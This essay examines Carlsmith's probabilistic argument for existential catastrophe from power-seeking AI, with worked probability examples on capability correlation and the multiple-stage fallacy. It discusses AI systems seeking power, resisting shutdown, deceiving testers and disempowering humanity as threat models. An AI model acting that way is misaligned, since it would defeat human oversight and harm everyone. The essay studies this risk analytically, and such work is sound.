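# Capability differences above the threshold in Carlsmith-style arguments for AI catastrophe

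## The six premises and the capability threshold

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, who then worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a long report estimating how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He split the scenario into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%.

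The premises rest on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans to achieve an objective will usually make more progress with more money, computing resources and influence, and it will make none if someone switches it off. So unlike a leaking nuclear plant, a capable planner may actively work against its designers if its objective differs from what they had in mind.

Two of Carlsmith's terms run through the premises. An *APS system* is an AI system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A *PS-misaligned* system is one that would seek power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives, and it is "practically" PS-misaligned if it would do so on inputs it will in fact meet. (A system that would grab power only in some situation that never arises is PS-misaligned, but not practically so.)

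| Premise | In plain words | Assumes | 2021 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | – | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 1 | 80% |
| 3. Misalignment | It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% |
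| 4. Deployment | Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% |

The names are shorthand; Carlsmith only numbers his premises. The product of the six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1%. Carlsmith says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which not all six premises hold.

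He gives short reasons for each number. The 65% on feasibility is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He puts 80% on incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks, though he leaves some room for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He uses "incentives" in a thin sense. For example, if people buy tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer non-flammable ones.

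His 40% on misalignment reflects his uncertainty about both how hard practical alignment is in absolute terms and how often a misaligned system would look good enough to deploy. Given that such systems are easy to build and tempting to use, he thinks it more likely than not that some less careful actor will deploy one and large failures will follow, so he gives deployment 65%. He gives disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, by his count about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the loss of human control. He admits that he has not thought very much about the final 95%.

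Carlsmith asks readers to treat these estimates as tentative. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall probability to more than 10%. The note did not change the six separate figures, so any calculation from the premises has to use the 2021 numbers.

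The probabilities are conditional on the premises in the "Assumes" column. Carlsmith's 40% on disempowerment is his probability that AI disempowers humanity given that APS systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so it is not his overall probability of disempowerment. If the assumptions change, the number should change too. In an appendix, Carlsmith recasts the argument with three premises and no separate premise about incentives. He gives the misalignment premise 35% there, compared with 40% in the longer version, and explains that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy.

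### What counts as an APS system

*Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, grant significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as the whole can more or less fully automate the tasks. Because the definition requires only some set of such tasks, a system that surpassed every human hacker but was mediocre at everything else could qualify if it also had the other two properties.

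*Agentic planning* means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. For Carlsmith, a system qualifies, whatever algorithm it uses, if it does something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, if it does not choose its outputs to promote objectives of its own.

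A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses in planning are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a rough test, it should be able to predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has only one of the three properties. It plans, but it lacks advanced capability because skill at Go confers almost no power, and it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. It is therefore not an APS system. An AI system would qualify if it ran offensive hacking operations better than the best human teams, planned each operation itself, and could foresee how a shutdown or access to more computers would affect its plans. Carlsmith, writing in 2021, named no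 existing system with all three properties.

In this report, *threshold* means the minimum amount of the three properties that a system needs to count as APS under these definitions. All three come in degrees. Carlsmith says so explicitly about strategic awareness, and he describes resemblance to human planning as a spectrum. The definitions also leave related properties open. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares Carlsmith's premises with its own related claims in an appendix, lists "situational awareness" as a precondition, meaning that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith expects sophisticated, strategically aware systems to understand what their testers are looking for. But a system could meet his definition as written and still be unable to tell a test from deployment, which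 would matter a good deal to anyone testing it.

### Why the threshold seems to take care of capability

Severe cold bursts water pipes and stops cars from starting. Someone who hears that a neighbour's pipes have burst should therefore think their own car is less likely to start, although the pipes don't affect it. The cold is a *common cause*, a single factor that changes the probability of several events.

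The capability of AI systems looks like a common cause of the outcomes in Carlsmith's later premises. (Capability here means how well AI systems perform the tasks that confer power. It has many dimensions, so treating it as a single scale is a simplification.) In some possible futures, AI doesn't get far beyond programs like AlphaGo in the next few decades. No AI system in those futures deceives the people who test it, causes a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, or displaces humanity. Dangerous misalignment, harmful deployment and disempowerment all fail to happen for the same reason, which is that the systems aren't capable enough. In futures with extremely capable systems, all three are at least live possibilities. Someone who estimated the three probabilities separately across this whole range of futures and then multiplied them would miss that the outcomes are correlated, and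 could end up with a product much too low.

Premise 1 of Carlsmith's argument says that APS systems are feasible, and every later premise is conditional on it. Futures in which AI stays weak fall within the 35% probability that premise 1 is false, and they play no further part in the calculation. Premises 3 and 4 are also worded to cover only APS systems, so a weak system could not satisfy them whatever it did. (Carlsmith notes that systems short of the threshold might also seek power in misaligned ways, but he counts those cases outside the six premises.) Weak AI would be the most obvious reason for the later premises to fail together. Since premise 1 already excludes it, it is natural to conclude that capability no longer affects whether they do.

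The conclusion goes further than the premise allows. Premise 1 sets a minimum capability and a deadline, but it leaves open how far past the minimum AI systems will be. Similarly, if we know only that the temperature will be below freezing tonight, we can rule out the warm conditions in which pipes and cars are both fine, but we still don't know whether it will be one degree below or twenty-five, which matters for both.

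### Where Carlsmith's own text raises the doubt

The gap between minimum and maximum matters because Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, so systems above it can differ in how dangerous they are. He explains in section 2.1.1 that he wanted to pick out systems whose capabilities make their power-seeking worth taking seriously, in aggregate, as a possible route to human disempowerment. He does not think this requires human-level AI, superintelligence or "AGI", and he expects most of his discussion to apply to stronger systems too. But he says he is erring on the side of including "weaker" systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and that this is worth bearing in mind when assigning the overall probabilities.

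In a footnote to the same passage, Carlsmith says he is aiming for a condition that is necessary for danger rather than one that is sufficient. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists. If he is right, a threshold low enough to include every dangerous system also includes systems that could not do much harm, while a higher one excludes some that could. With the low threshold, "APS systems are feasible" is true whether the best systems only just beat human experts at a few important tasks or outclass every human institution, though the probability of disempowerment surely differs between the two cases.

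Systems above the threshold can differ widely in capability, as Carlsmith makes explicit in Section 6.3, on the competition for power between humans and misaligned systems. He separates "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", whether in one domain or in many, and says that PS-misaligned APS systems might fall at a wide variety of points in between. He also observes that a system can outperform the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, without outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best available technology.

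In explaining his 40% on misalignment, Carlsmith lists a system's capabilities among the variables that determine whether it is practically aligned. In explaining why the deployment premise might be false, he mentions that the misaligned systems might have limited capabilities and so do less damage. Neither remark would make sense if premises 1 and 2 had already settled how capable the systems are. The remarks show that he had the remaining variation in mind when he considered each of these premises, but not whether he revised his view of the systems' capabilities from one premise to the next. For instance, he may or may not have supposed, when estimating the chance of disempowerment, that systems which had already done a trillion dollars of damage were probably well above the minimum.

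The multiplication depends on this second step. By the chain rule of probability, the product is correct if each premise's probability is conditional on all the earlier premises, including what they imply about capability. Carlsmith notes that arguments with many steps can be biased because people find it hard to imagine having really updated on the earlier premises, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He also notes that when he sampled the premises' probabilities from ranges, he failed to capture some kinds of correlation.

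At the end of section 8, after multiplying his figures, Carlsmith remarks that they are for 2070 in particular, and that later dates, or conditioning on the development of "sufficiently advanced" systems, would raise them. If "sufficiently advanced" means well above the threshold, he is saying that more capability makes catastrophe more likely even among APS systems. If it just means "advanced enough to count as APS", then conditioning on such systems replaces the 65% of premise 1 with 100%, and the product rises from 5.1% to 7.9% without any change in the other five figures. Because the remark fits both readings, it is weak evidence by itself. The case for doubt rests on the low threshold and on the range of capability that Carlsmith describes above it.

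Carlsmith did not raise the threshold later. In March 2023 he announced a version of the report less than half as long as the original (Carlsmith 2023, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included this version in their collection *Essays on Longtermism* under the title "Existential risk from power-seeking AI". In the essay he keeps the APS condition, which a system can still satisfy without surpassing humans in every domain. His overall estimate is again greater than 10%, this time for the chance that he lives to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered by AI.

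Every premise after the first is conditional on APS systems, which can differ greatly in capability. Assuming APS systems therefore may not stop capability from making misalignment, deployment and disempowerment likely together. If stronger APS systems are harder to align, more tempting to deploy and harder to stop, the premises remain linked above the threshold, and evidence for one is indirect evidence for the others. If greater capability makes some of the premises more likely and others less likely, the link could be weak or even negative.

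## What conditioning on a threshold removes and what it leaves

Some fairly simple probability theory shows how much difference it makes that premise 1 fixes only a minimum capability and not an exact one.

### Screening off

Suppose that cold is the only thing burst pipes and stalled cars have in common. A driver who knows that it is exactly −25°C outside learns nothing more about the car on hearing that a neighbour's pipes have burst. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach analysed this pattern in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956. In his terms, the temperature *screens off* the pipes from the car: for anyone who knows the temperature, the two events are independent. If C is the common cause and A and B are its effects, this means that

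$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C) \times P(B \mid C)$$

where the vertical bar stands for "given".

Reichenbach was writing about causes that either happen or don't. Someone who learns that such a cause has happened knows everything relevant about it, so the correlation between its effects disappears. But temperature can take many values below freezing, so learning only that it is below freezing can leave some correlation between its effects.

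Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all freezing nights are mild, around −1°C, and half are severe, around −25°C. On a mild night the pipes burst with probability 2% and the car fails with probability 4%. On a severe night these probabilities are 40% and 60%. For a freezing night of unknown severity, they average 21% for the pipes and 32% for the car. If frost screened off one from the other, both would happen on 0.21 × 0.32, or 6.7%, of freezing nights, but both happen on 12%. Burst pipes make it about 95% likely that the night is severe, so a driver who already knows about the frost should still raise the probability of car trouble from 32% to 57%.

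The same goes for learning that APS systems are feasible. Evidence about one premise can still shift the probability of another by making some of the remaining futures more likely.

Conditioning on a threshold is sometimes enough to remove the correlation that comes from a shared cause. If cars were just as likely to fail at −1°C as at −25°C, a driver who already knew about the frost would learn nothing about the car from burst pipes. Likewise, conditioning on the capability threshold would be enough if AI systems above it hardly differed in capability, or if those differences affected the probability of at most one later premise.

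### The average of a product and the product of averages

Let $C$ be the capability of the APS systems, treated as a single scale. Let $p_3(c)$, $p_4(c)$ and $p_5(c)$ be the probabilities of misalignment, deployment and disempowerment when $C = c$. Premises 1 and 2 are assumed to hold throughout. Assume for now that only capability links premises 3, 4 and 5, so they are independent at any fixed value of $C$.

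At level $c$, the probability that all three premises hold is then just $p_3(c)\,p_4(c)\,p_5(c)$. Nobody knows the level, so the overall probability is the average of this product over all the levels above the threshold:

$$P(3, 4, 5 \mid 1, 2) = E[\,p_3(C)\,p_4(C)\,p_5(C)\,]$$

Here $E$ means an average in which each level of capability counts in proportion to its probability, given premises 1 and 2.

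Now take someone who considers each premise separately and bears in mind only that APS systems exist and that there are strong incentives to build them. For misalignment, this person will arrive at the average of $p_3$ over the possible levels of capability, and likewise for the other two premises. These averages are the *threshold-only probabilities*. Multiplying them gives

$$E[\,p_3(C)\,] \times E[\,p_4(C)\,] \times E[\,p_5(C)\,]$$

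which is a product of averages, whereas the true joint probability is an average of products. In general the two differ. With only two premises, the difference between them is a familiar quantity in statistics, the covariance:

$$P(3, 4) - P(3)\,P(4) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(p_3(C),\, p_4(C)\big)$$

All of these probabilities are again conditional on premises 1 and 2. At each level of capability, $p_3$ and $p_4$ each lie some amount above or below their own averages, and the covariance is the average of the product of these two deviations across all levels. It is positive if misalignment and deployment tend to be likely at the same levels of capability, negative if one tends to be likely where the other is unlikely, and zero if either probability is the same at every level.

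By Chebyshev's association inequality, if neither of two quantities falls as a third rises, the average of their product is at least as large as the product of their averages. Their covariance is therefore zero or positive.

The proof takes only a few lines. Draw two levels of capability, $c$ and $c'$, independently from the same distribution. Whichever is higher has the higher (or an equal) probability of misalignment, and also the higher (or an equal) probability of deployment. So the differences $p_3(c) - p_3(c')$ and $p_4(c) - p_4(c')$ never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging over both draws gives

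$$2E[\,p_3(C)\,p_4(C)\,] - 2E[\,p_3(C)\,]\,E[\,p_4(C)\,] \geq 0$$

and dividing by two gives the inequality.

The inequality extends to three premises. Because probabilities are never negative, $p_3 p_4$ also never falls as capability rises, so the same argument applies to $p_3 p_4$ and $p_5$. Therefore, if no premise becomes less likely as capability rises, the product of the threshold-only probabilities is at most the true joint probability, whatever the shape of the three curves and however capability is distributed above the threshold. That condition could fail for deployment, since people might refuse to deploy the most capable systems. If one curve falls and the other two rise, we can no longer tell from the inequality whether the product is too low or too high.

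### An example with three bands

The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. Nobody has measured the numbers needed to calculate the size, so the example below uses invented ones. Only their averages match Carlsmith's figures, which are 40% for misalignment, 65% for deployment and 40% for disempowerment. The example splits the range above the threshold into three capability bands. In the low band, AI systems only just beat the best humans at a few important tasks, and in the high band they outclass whole human organisations.

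| Capability band | Weight | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.142 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 0.549 |
| Weighted average | | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.165 |

Each band's weight is its probability given premises 1 and 2. Within each band, the last column is the product of the three before it. Its weighted average, 16.5%, is the joint probability. Multiplying the averages at the foot of the other three columns gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 10.4%. With Carlsmith's figures for feasibility, incentives and catastrophe (65%, 80% and 95%), the probability of existential catastrophe is 8.1% using the joint probability and 5.1% using the product of the averages.

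The high band has a fifth of the weight but contributes 11.0 of the 16.5 percentage points. Those 11.0 points exceed the total for all three bands calculated from the separate averages.

With these numbers, conditioning on the threshold removes about half of the error that comes from multiplying averages. This calculation treats premise 2 as certain and leaves premise 6 aside. In the 35% of futures where APS systems aren't feasible, premises 3 to 5 cannot hold. Averaging over all futures, including those, gives about 26%, 42% and 26% for the three premises, and their product is 2.9%. Conditioning on the threshold and then multiplying the averages gives 0.65 × 10.4%, or 6.8%. The correct answer is 0.65 × 16.5%, or 10.7%.

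The result depends heavily on how steeply the probabilities rise from band to band. If each were half as far from its average, disempowerment, for instance, would have probabilities of about 0.30, 0.43 and 0.61 instead of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.825. The joint probability would then be 11.9% and the overall total 5.9%, close to the original 5.1%. The error shrinks faster than the differences between the bands because each covariance multiplies two deviations, so halving both reduces the covariance to a quarter.

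### Why the chain rule still works

It would be a mistake to conclude that multiplying six probabilities is the wrong method. By the chain rule,

$$P(3, 4, 5) = P(3) \times P(4 \mid 3) \times P(5 \mid 3, 4)$$

with everything again conditional on premises 1 and 2. This equation is exact, however strongly the premises depend on one another. Applied to the example, it has to give 16.5%, and it does, as long as the second and third factors are the *fully conditional probabilities*, which take account of everything the earlier premises imply about capability.

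Those factors come from updating the weights of the bands. Misalignment has a probability of 0.70 in the high band and 0.25 in the low band, so granting premise 3 makes the high band more likely. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each band is its old weight times the probability of premise 3 in that band, divided by the average probability of 0.40. Granting premise 4 requires another update of the same kind.

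| Premises granted | Low | Middle | High | Probability of the next premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Premise 3: 0.40 |
| 1–3 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | Premise 4: 0.725 |
| 1–4 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.46 | Premise 5: 0.568 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Multiplying the three probabilities on the right gives 16.5%, the same as the average over the bands.

By the disempowerment step, the weight of the high band has more than doubled. Anyone estimating premise 5 should therefore have more capable AI systems in mind than when they estimated premise 3, although the definition of an APS system hasn't changed. Most of the correction comes at this last step. The probability of deployment rises from 65% to 72.5%, while the probability of disempowerment rises from 40% to almost 57%, because it varies most between the bands and comes after two updates.

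Any error therefore comes from the probabilities someone multiplies. Carlsmith asks for the right ones, since he makes each premise conditional on all the earlier ones. The product is wrong only if someone uses probabilities conditioned on the threshold alone. This is an easy mistake to make, because the question "how likely is it that misaligned APS systems would disempower humanity?" seems answerable without first considering what premises 3 and 4 imply about the systems.

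Carlsmith clearly updates some of his estimates. He writes that once he conditions on premises 2 and 3, the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot", and that after a trillion dollars of damage "things are looking dire". But neither remark shows whether he also raised his estimate of how capable the systems are.

If he did, his 65% and 40% are already fully conditional, and 5.1% needs no correction. His threshold-only probabilities would then be lower. If the probabilities of deployment and disempowerment rise from band to band in the same proportions as in the example, and the probabilities of misalignment are unchanged, fully conditional figures of 65% and 40% correspond to threshold-only figures of about 58% and 28%. A critic who raised Carlsmith's total to 8.1% based on the example would be counting capability twice.

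### Other common causes

The calculation with bands assumes that the premises are independent within each band. But premise 5 is that some of *this* power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity, where "this" refers to the damaging power-seeking in premise 4. Taken literally, premise 5 can be true only if premise 4 is, so the two cannot be independent at any level of capability.

The example avoids the problem by reading premise 5 as the claim that, if misaligned systems did a trillion dollars of damage, humans would fail to stop them from going on to disempower nearly everyone. Read literally, premise 5 also includes the chance that the damage happens at all, so its threshold-only probability would be about 30% rather than 40%. Multiplying this by the probability of premise 4 would count that chance twice, and the product of the three threshold-only probabilities would fall to 7.8%,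 even further below the true 16.5%.

Even with the wording sorted out, factors other than capability, such as how well institutions respond to trouble, could affect several premises together. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any really large failure. In a warning shot, people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking by a comparatively weak system. He points out that premise 4 can be true only if the response to those warnings was inadequate. So premise 4 being true is some evidence that institutions respond badly to warnings, and such institutions are also more likely to lose control after a bigger failure. This connection doesn't depend on which band the AI systems are in.

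Carlsmith thinks that an adequate response to failures will probably have to address one or more of their causes: the difficulty of aligning the systems, the strong incentives to use them anyway, and the number of people in a position to take the risk. These are also the main reasons premises 3 and 4 might be true. If they are severe enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage, they are likely to hinder the recovery too.

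The speed of progress may also matter. Carlsmith argues that if capabilities escalate quickly, the world has less time to gain experience with alignment failures and correct them. This makes it more likely that someone deploys a dangerous system without understanding it, and that any correction comes too late. These risks could differ a lot between two futures with equally capable systems if one took a year to build them and the other took twenty.

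In the example's middle band, deployment has a probability of 0.70 and disempowerment 0.45. Suppose these are averages over two equally likely kinds of future: a careless one, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, and a careful one, with 0.50 and 0.30. Both premises then hold with probability 34.5%, but multiplying 0.70 by 0.45 gives only 31.5%. The product is too low because carelessness raises both probabilities, and splitting the calculation by capability doesn't account for that.

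A common cause can also make one premise more likely and another less likely. If people use AI systems very widely, there are more chances for one of them to do serious damage, which makes premise 4 more likely. But wide use could also make premise 5 less likely, by giving humans more well-behaved systems with which to detect and contain the misaligned ones. Carlsmith expects AI to strengthen defences of this sort.

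The chain rule remains exact in all of these cases, but a fully conditional probability has to reflect whatever the earlier premises imply about institutions, alignment and the speed of progress, as well as capability. That is hard for someone making six quick estimates.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Estimating probabilities in this way can lead to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists Yudkowsky's three components of the fallacy. People don't update far enough after each stage. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable.

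Carlsmith raises the same three concerns about his own argument in section 8, citing Yudkowsky. Worry (I) is that people treat the premises as less correlated than they are, (II) is that the answer may depend too much on the number of premises, and (III) is that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. Capability above the threshold is a case of (I). The other two worries would remain even if all AI systems above the threshold were equally capable.

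A fictional dialogue, *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, illustrates how large the effect can get. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 90%, and someone presents it as a chain of 24 smaller claims that all have to be true. A reader who treats the smaller claims as independent and gives each one 95% will end up at 29%. To get back to 90%, the reader would have to give each one 99.6%, which most people would feel was overconfident. But if the claims have causes in common, each one that turns out true is evidence for the next, and probabilities that high may be reasonable towards the end of the chain.

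In the dialogue, this is an objection to pessimism about AI. One character argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that human precautions won't succeed against all of them on the first try. The other replies that the same reasoning would have "proved" image generators impossible, since they had to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Image generators exist anyway, because learning to do one of these things is not independent of learning the others.

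The chain here consists of successes, so treating its links as independent makes catastrophe look too likely. The same mistake makes catastrophe look too unlikely in Carlsmith's argument, where the chain consists of failures. The multiple-stage fallacy can therefore favour either optimists or pessimists, depending on which side wants the conjunction to be improbable.

A commenter on the dialogue objects to the name "multiple stage fallacy" and jokes that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. In the commenter's view, people go wrong by treating optional stages as required or by not conditioning properly on the earlier ones. Before estimating the probability of D given A, B and C, one should imagine a world where all three have happened and ask what one would have learned from that.

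The commenter illustrates this with a development team that notices and fixes three problems, one after another. We should now think it *less* likely that the team will prevent a fourth, since it repaired the first three rather than foreseeing them. We should be more confident in a team that had prevented all three. The common cause here is the team's foresight. If we already knew exactly how good that foresight was, neither record would be evidence about the fourth problem.

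The commenter is right about the equation, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny it. In the version Harms quotes, Yudkowsky's first component is that one needs to multiply conditional probabilities and update far enough. He and the commenter leave open how often people who intend to condition on the earlier stages succeed.

Harms takes up that question in a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger splits the route to catastrophe into five stages and multiplies their probabilities to get 2.6%. He gives 90% to people building superintelligent agents, 30% to ordinary training failing to align them, 30% to more sophisticated methods failing as well, 40% to humans not shutting the systems down after near misses, and 80% to the systems being able to disempower humanity. He denies committing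 the multiple-stage fallacy because he is "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages".

Harms answers that telling oneself this is not enough. He objects in particular to the blogger's suggestion of taking an "outside view" of each step. Suppose someone splits humanity's survival over the next hundred years into a hundred separate years. They might reason that they know little about a year such as 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving it sounds sensible. Doing this for every year gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. But people who had lived alongside superintelligence from 2026 until 2093 would have very good evidence that it was safe, so 99% would probably be much too low an estimate for them.

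This example shows how the mistake happens but doesn't show that the blogger made it. His second and third stages are a better test. Both could fail because alignment is harder than he thinks, so if ordinary training has already failed, he should be more pessimistic about the sophisticated methods than he was at the start. He gives both failures 30%. Perhaps he has updated as he should, and would have given the sophisticated methods a much lower chance of failing if he hadn't been assuming that ordinary training fails. Or perhaps 30% just felt about right both times. The figure is compatible with either explanation, and so are Carlsmith's 65% and 40%.

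Carlsmith tried to check his numbers with a three-premise version of the argument in his appendix, which he offers as a first step against worry (II) and "possibly" worry (I). In it, he assigns a single probability, 20%, to everything from deployment to catastrophe. The corresponding figures in the six-premise version multiply to 24.7% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). The single estimate is slightly lower than this product, whereas we might expect it to be higher if he had been forgetting to update between the later premises. The shorter argument as a whole again gives about 5%.

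This is mildly reassuring, but a merged estimate can go wrong in the same way. He still has to ask what the misalignment premise, if true, implies about capability, and if he overlooked this in the longer version, he could easily have overlooked it again. He was also trying to keep his probabilities consistent between versions, and admits that he had "gotten used to thinking in terms of the six premises", so the 20% is hardly an independent check on the 24.7%.

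## How much capability variation remains above the threshold

The more capability varies among the futures in which APS systems are feasible, the more strongly it can link the later premises. Capability can vary *between futures*, since progress might stall soon after the first APS systems or continue until AI systems outclass every human organisation. It can vary *between systems* in a single future, where a company's best model and a cheaper, weaker rival might both count as APS. It can also vary *over time*, because the best systems ten years after the threshold is crossed will usually be more capable than the first APS systems.

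Only differences between possible futures can correlate the premises, because the covariance formula averages over futures. Suppose every possible future had the same mix of strong and weak systems, and the systems improved at the same pace from the same date. The systems might differ enormously, but anyone who knew the mix would learn nothing more about capability from finding out that premise 3 is true. Differences between systems and over time still matter because they determine which level of capability each premise depends on, and because nobody knows the mix or the pace in advance.

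### Which systems matter for which premise

Premise 3 compares how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned APS systems, so it depends mainly on a *typical* system that developers would want to build. Premise 4 depends most on the *most capable deployed* systems, because one very dangerous system could be enough to make it true. However, Carlsmith counts the damage collectively, and many weaker systems could also cause a trillion dollars of damage together. Premise 5 concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", so it depends on *all the misaligned systems together* and on the strength of whatever opposes them.

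Two futures could have equally capable typical systems but differ in how capable the best system is. For example, a single company might be far ahead in one future while everyone else is barely above the threshold, whereas a dozen companies might be level in the other.

Let $M$ be the capability of a typical APS system and $T$ that of the most capable deployed one. If the probability of premise 3 rises in a straight line with $M$, and that of premise 4 in a straight line with $T$, then

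$$\mathrm{Cov}(p_3, p_4) = s_3\, s_4\, \rho\, \sigma_M\, \sigma_T$$

where $s_3$ and $s_4$ are the slopes of the two lines, $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_T$ are the standard deviations of $M$ and $T$ across futures, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.7 would give 70% of the covariance that we would calculate by treating the typical and the most capable system as one. Using a single number for capability therefore tends to overstate the coupling, though not by much if the whole field advances together.

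Today's systems already differ a good deal in capability. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from tasks in eleven commercially valuable fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored 2.7%. The most capable systems may be missing from such comparisons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones.

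### One scale for many skills

The three properties of an APS system don't have to increase together. A system can meet Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning even if it only answers questions, plans only when someone gives it a task, and has no long-term objectives. Another system might pursue a single project for years without supervision. Both are agentic planners, but the second has far more opportunity to benefit from acquiring power.

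Strategic awareness can also go well beyond the roughly human level that the threshold requires. A much more aware system could predict a government's reaction to a particular move better than the government's own advisers could. An AI system could have this kind of insight but be mediocre at engineering, or excel at engineering with only a basic grasp of politics.

Even advanced capability alone consists of many skills. On GDPx, every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The ranking also depends on which fields are included. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Without the three fields in which filters intervened, Astra moves from third place to first.

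The evaluation non-profit METR has found the same unevenness with a different measure. An AI system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. But of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. These are mostly software tasks, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

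Uneven capabilities weaken the coupling between premises if the premises depend on different skills. Suppose deployment depends mostly on commercial usefulness, and disempowerment mostly on hacking and strategy. If usefulness is only weakly correlated with skill at hacking and strategy, premise 4 will be only weak evidence for premise 5 through capability. But these skills have common causes, such as larger training runs and better algorithms, and most have improved together so far. A single scale of capability is therefore a reasonable first approximation, though it probably overstates the coupling.

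### How much a cut-off removes

Suppose capability is a single scale and the probabilities of two premises increase linearly with it. The covariance of those probabilities is then the variance of capability multiplied by the two slopes. How much the covariance changes when we condition on a threshold therefore depends on how much of the variance remains above the threshold.

For a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a cut at $t$ leaves this share of the variance:

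$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C \mid C > t)}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \alpha\lambda - \lambda^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{1 - \Phi(\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cut's distance from the mean in standard deviations, $\varphi(\alpha)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $\alpha$, and $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $\alpha$. With a cut at the median, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.798, so the share is 1 − 0.637, or 36%.

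Other distributions behave very differently:

| Futures above the cut | Position on the bell curve | Variance left: uniform | Variance left: normal | Variance left: exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.39 standard deviations below the mean | 42% | 46% | 100% |
| 50% | At the median | 25% | 36% | 100% |
| 16% | One standard deviation above | 2.5% | 20% | 100% |
| 2.3% | Two standard deviations above | 0.05% | 11% | 100% |

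The first row corresponds to Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1. If capability in 2070 were normally distributed, assuming premise 1 would remove a little over half the variance. Under a uniform distribution, in which every level up to some maximum is equally likely, it would remove slightly more.

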